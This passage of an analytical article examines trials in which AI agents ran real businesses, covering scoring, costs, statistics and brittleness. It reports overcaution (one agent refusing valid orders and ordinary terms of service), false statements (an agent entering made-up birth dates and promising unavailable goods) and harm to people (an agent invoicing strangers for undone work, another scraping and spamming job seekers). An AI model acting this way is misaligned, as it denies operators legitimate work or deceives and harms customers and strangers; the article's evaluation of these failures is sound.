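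A ranking by revenue would have had the opposite problem, since an agent could raise its score by making more sales, however much it spent to get them. In longer runs with fixed costs such as rent, an agent that did nothing would lose money, as a real shop would. Andon Labs could also publish the result of a business that does nothing as a baseline.

### Errors of caution and of invention

Some of Astra's inaction was a mistake even by the test's own scoring. It turned away willing buyers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. One case involved a Santa actor who could have met the deadline. Unlike cutting advertising, refusing a sale usually doesn't save money. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help.

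Neon had the opposite fault. It was the most independent of the three models, completing tasks that the other two sent to a human. But it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

When a form asks for a real person's birth date, an AI agent's caution is a problem that a scaffold could solve by giving the agent a human representative's details and stating which terms it may accept. Better tools would have helped less where caution led an agent to refuse customers, because the rule was clear enough and the orders fell within it.

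Neon would have looked better than Fable if they had been compared by the number of tasks completed without help. Evaluators have to distinguish the obstacles an agent overcame from those it got around with a false statement. The consequences of a false statement can also take more than 77 hours to appear, when a bank checks an identity or a customer complains.

An earlier trial by another company, Bottleneck Labs, had far fewer restrictions. The company gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None earned anything. After email providers blocked its messages, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs canceled all of the agents' invoices, which totaled $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them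 unwanted messages.

Almost all of the agents also chose to sleep most of the time. The agent running on Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages may have prevented similar spam in MMM-Bench, but the two trials also differed in models, tools and budgets, so they don't show how much the ban helped.

Bottleneck Labs published its computing costs, but MMM-Bench leaves them out. The Bottleneck Labs agents used about $2,800 worth of model calls, or roughly $400 each, and spent $360 on purchases, or roughly $51 each. If the MMM-Bench agents cost the same per hour to run, computing would have added about $6,400 to the 15 businesses' combined loss of $2,742. This estimate is rough, because prices and activity vary widely between models, but it suggests that running an agent could cost more than everything it spends on the business.

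### What the trials can show

Five businesses per model are too few to tell whether Fable or Neon did better. Their average losses differ by $54, and the standard error of that difference is about $83. If businesses varied as much as they did in this test, Andon Labs would need about 90 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $54. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would have been $128 instead of $203. Astra's lead over Neon is clearer, but it came from spending less. The difference in sales is more informative, with 11 for Fable against one and none for the other two models, although eight of Fable's 11 came from two businesses.

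The test also covered only three days in the holiday season, and the season could help a seller of Christmas products and hurt one that serves offices. Three days is too short to see most of the failures that appear in long runs, such as forgetting a policy from months earlier. The shop and the café have run for much longer, but there is only one of each.

None of these trials had a human operator working under matching conditions. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes that Andon Labs calls the café a "controlled experiment", but a control would be a second café with the same budget and a similar location, run by a person. Researchers did compare people with agents in MerchantBench, a simulation, and inexperienced people did far better than the best agent. That result can't show how many human owners would have made a profit in Cow Hollow or in 77 hours online.

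Andon Labs also has an interest in the outcome. In September it opened Pion, its platform for running autonomous businesses, to outside users as a research preview, and MMM-Bench ran on Pion. Saying that agents are close to making a profit could attract customers, but so could any publicity, and Barmann considers the shop a marketing tool. The company did report losses, a lost staff handbook and a box of eggs that nobody could cook. The larger problem is that it chooses which incidents to describe, so readers can't tell from its posts how often they happen.

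The founders told Observer that they use the shop to test the agent, not to make a profit. An owner who depended on the shop's income might have changed the stock or replaced the manager after losing $40,000. Andon Labs had reasons to continue the experiment, so its losses are a poor guide to how much money other companies would let an AI manager lose.

### Which losses show brittleness

An ordinary new business can choose unpopular products, pay for advertising that doesn't work and buy too many candles. An agent that does the same shows brittleness only if it keeps repeating these mistakes after its records show that they are mistakes, so three days of unprofitable advertising are weak evidence. Five months of running a shop with few customers are stronger evidence of poor judgment, but human shopkeepers also persist with bad ideas. Nobody has published the shop's sales by product, which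 could show whether Luna responded to what customers bought.

The bread, the attendance policy and the electrical cover are better examples. In each case the agent had already received the information it needed or could have asked a colleague for it. Human managers forget things too, but most would remember after one conversation that the metal plate in the floor is an electrical cover. The eggs are harder to classify, because a manager standing in the café would have seen that there was no stove. That error may have come more from Mona's limited view of the premises than from the length of the run.

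These clear cases of brittleness probably lost the businesses less money than the shortage of customers did. Even if Luna had enforced its attendance policy from the first day, its shop could still have been empty on a sunny afternoon. In MMM-Bench, three of Fable's businesses sold a total of five items for about $44.

That may be why current models make money in Andon Labs' simulated vending business but lose money in the real businesses. The simulated customers buy if the products and prices are reasonable. The real businesses had to give people a reason to come, and an agent can fail to do that even if it remembers every order and follows every rule.
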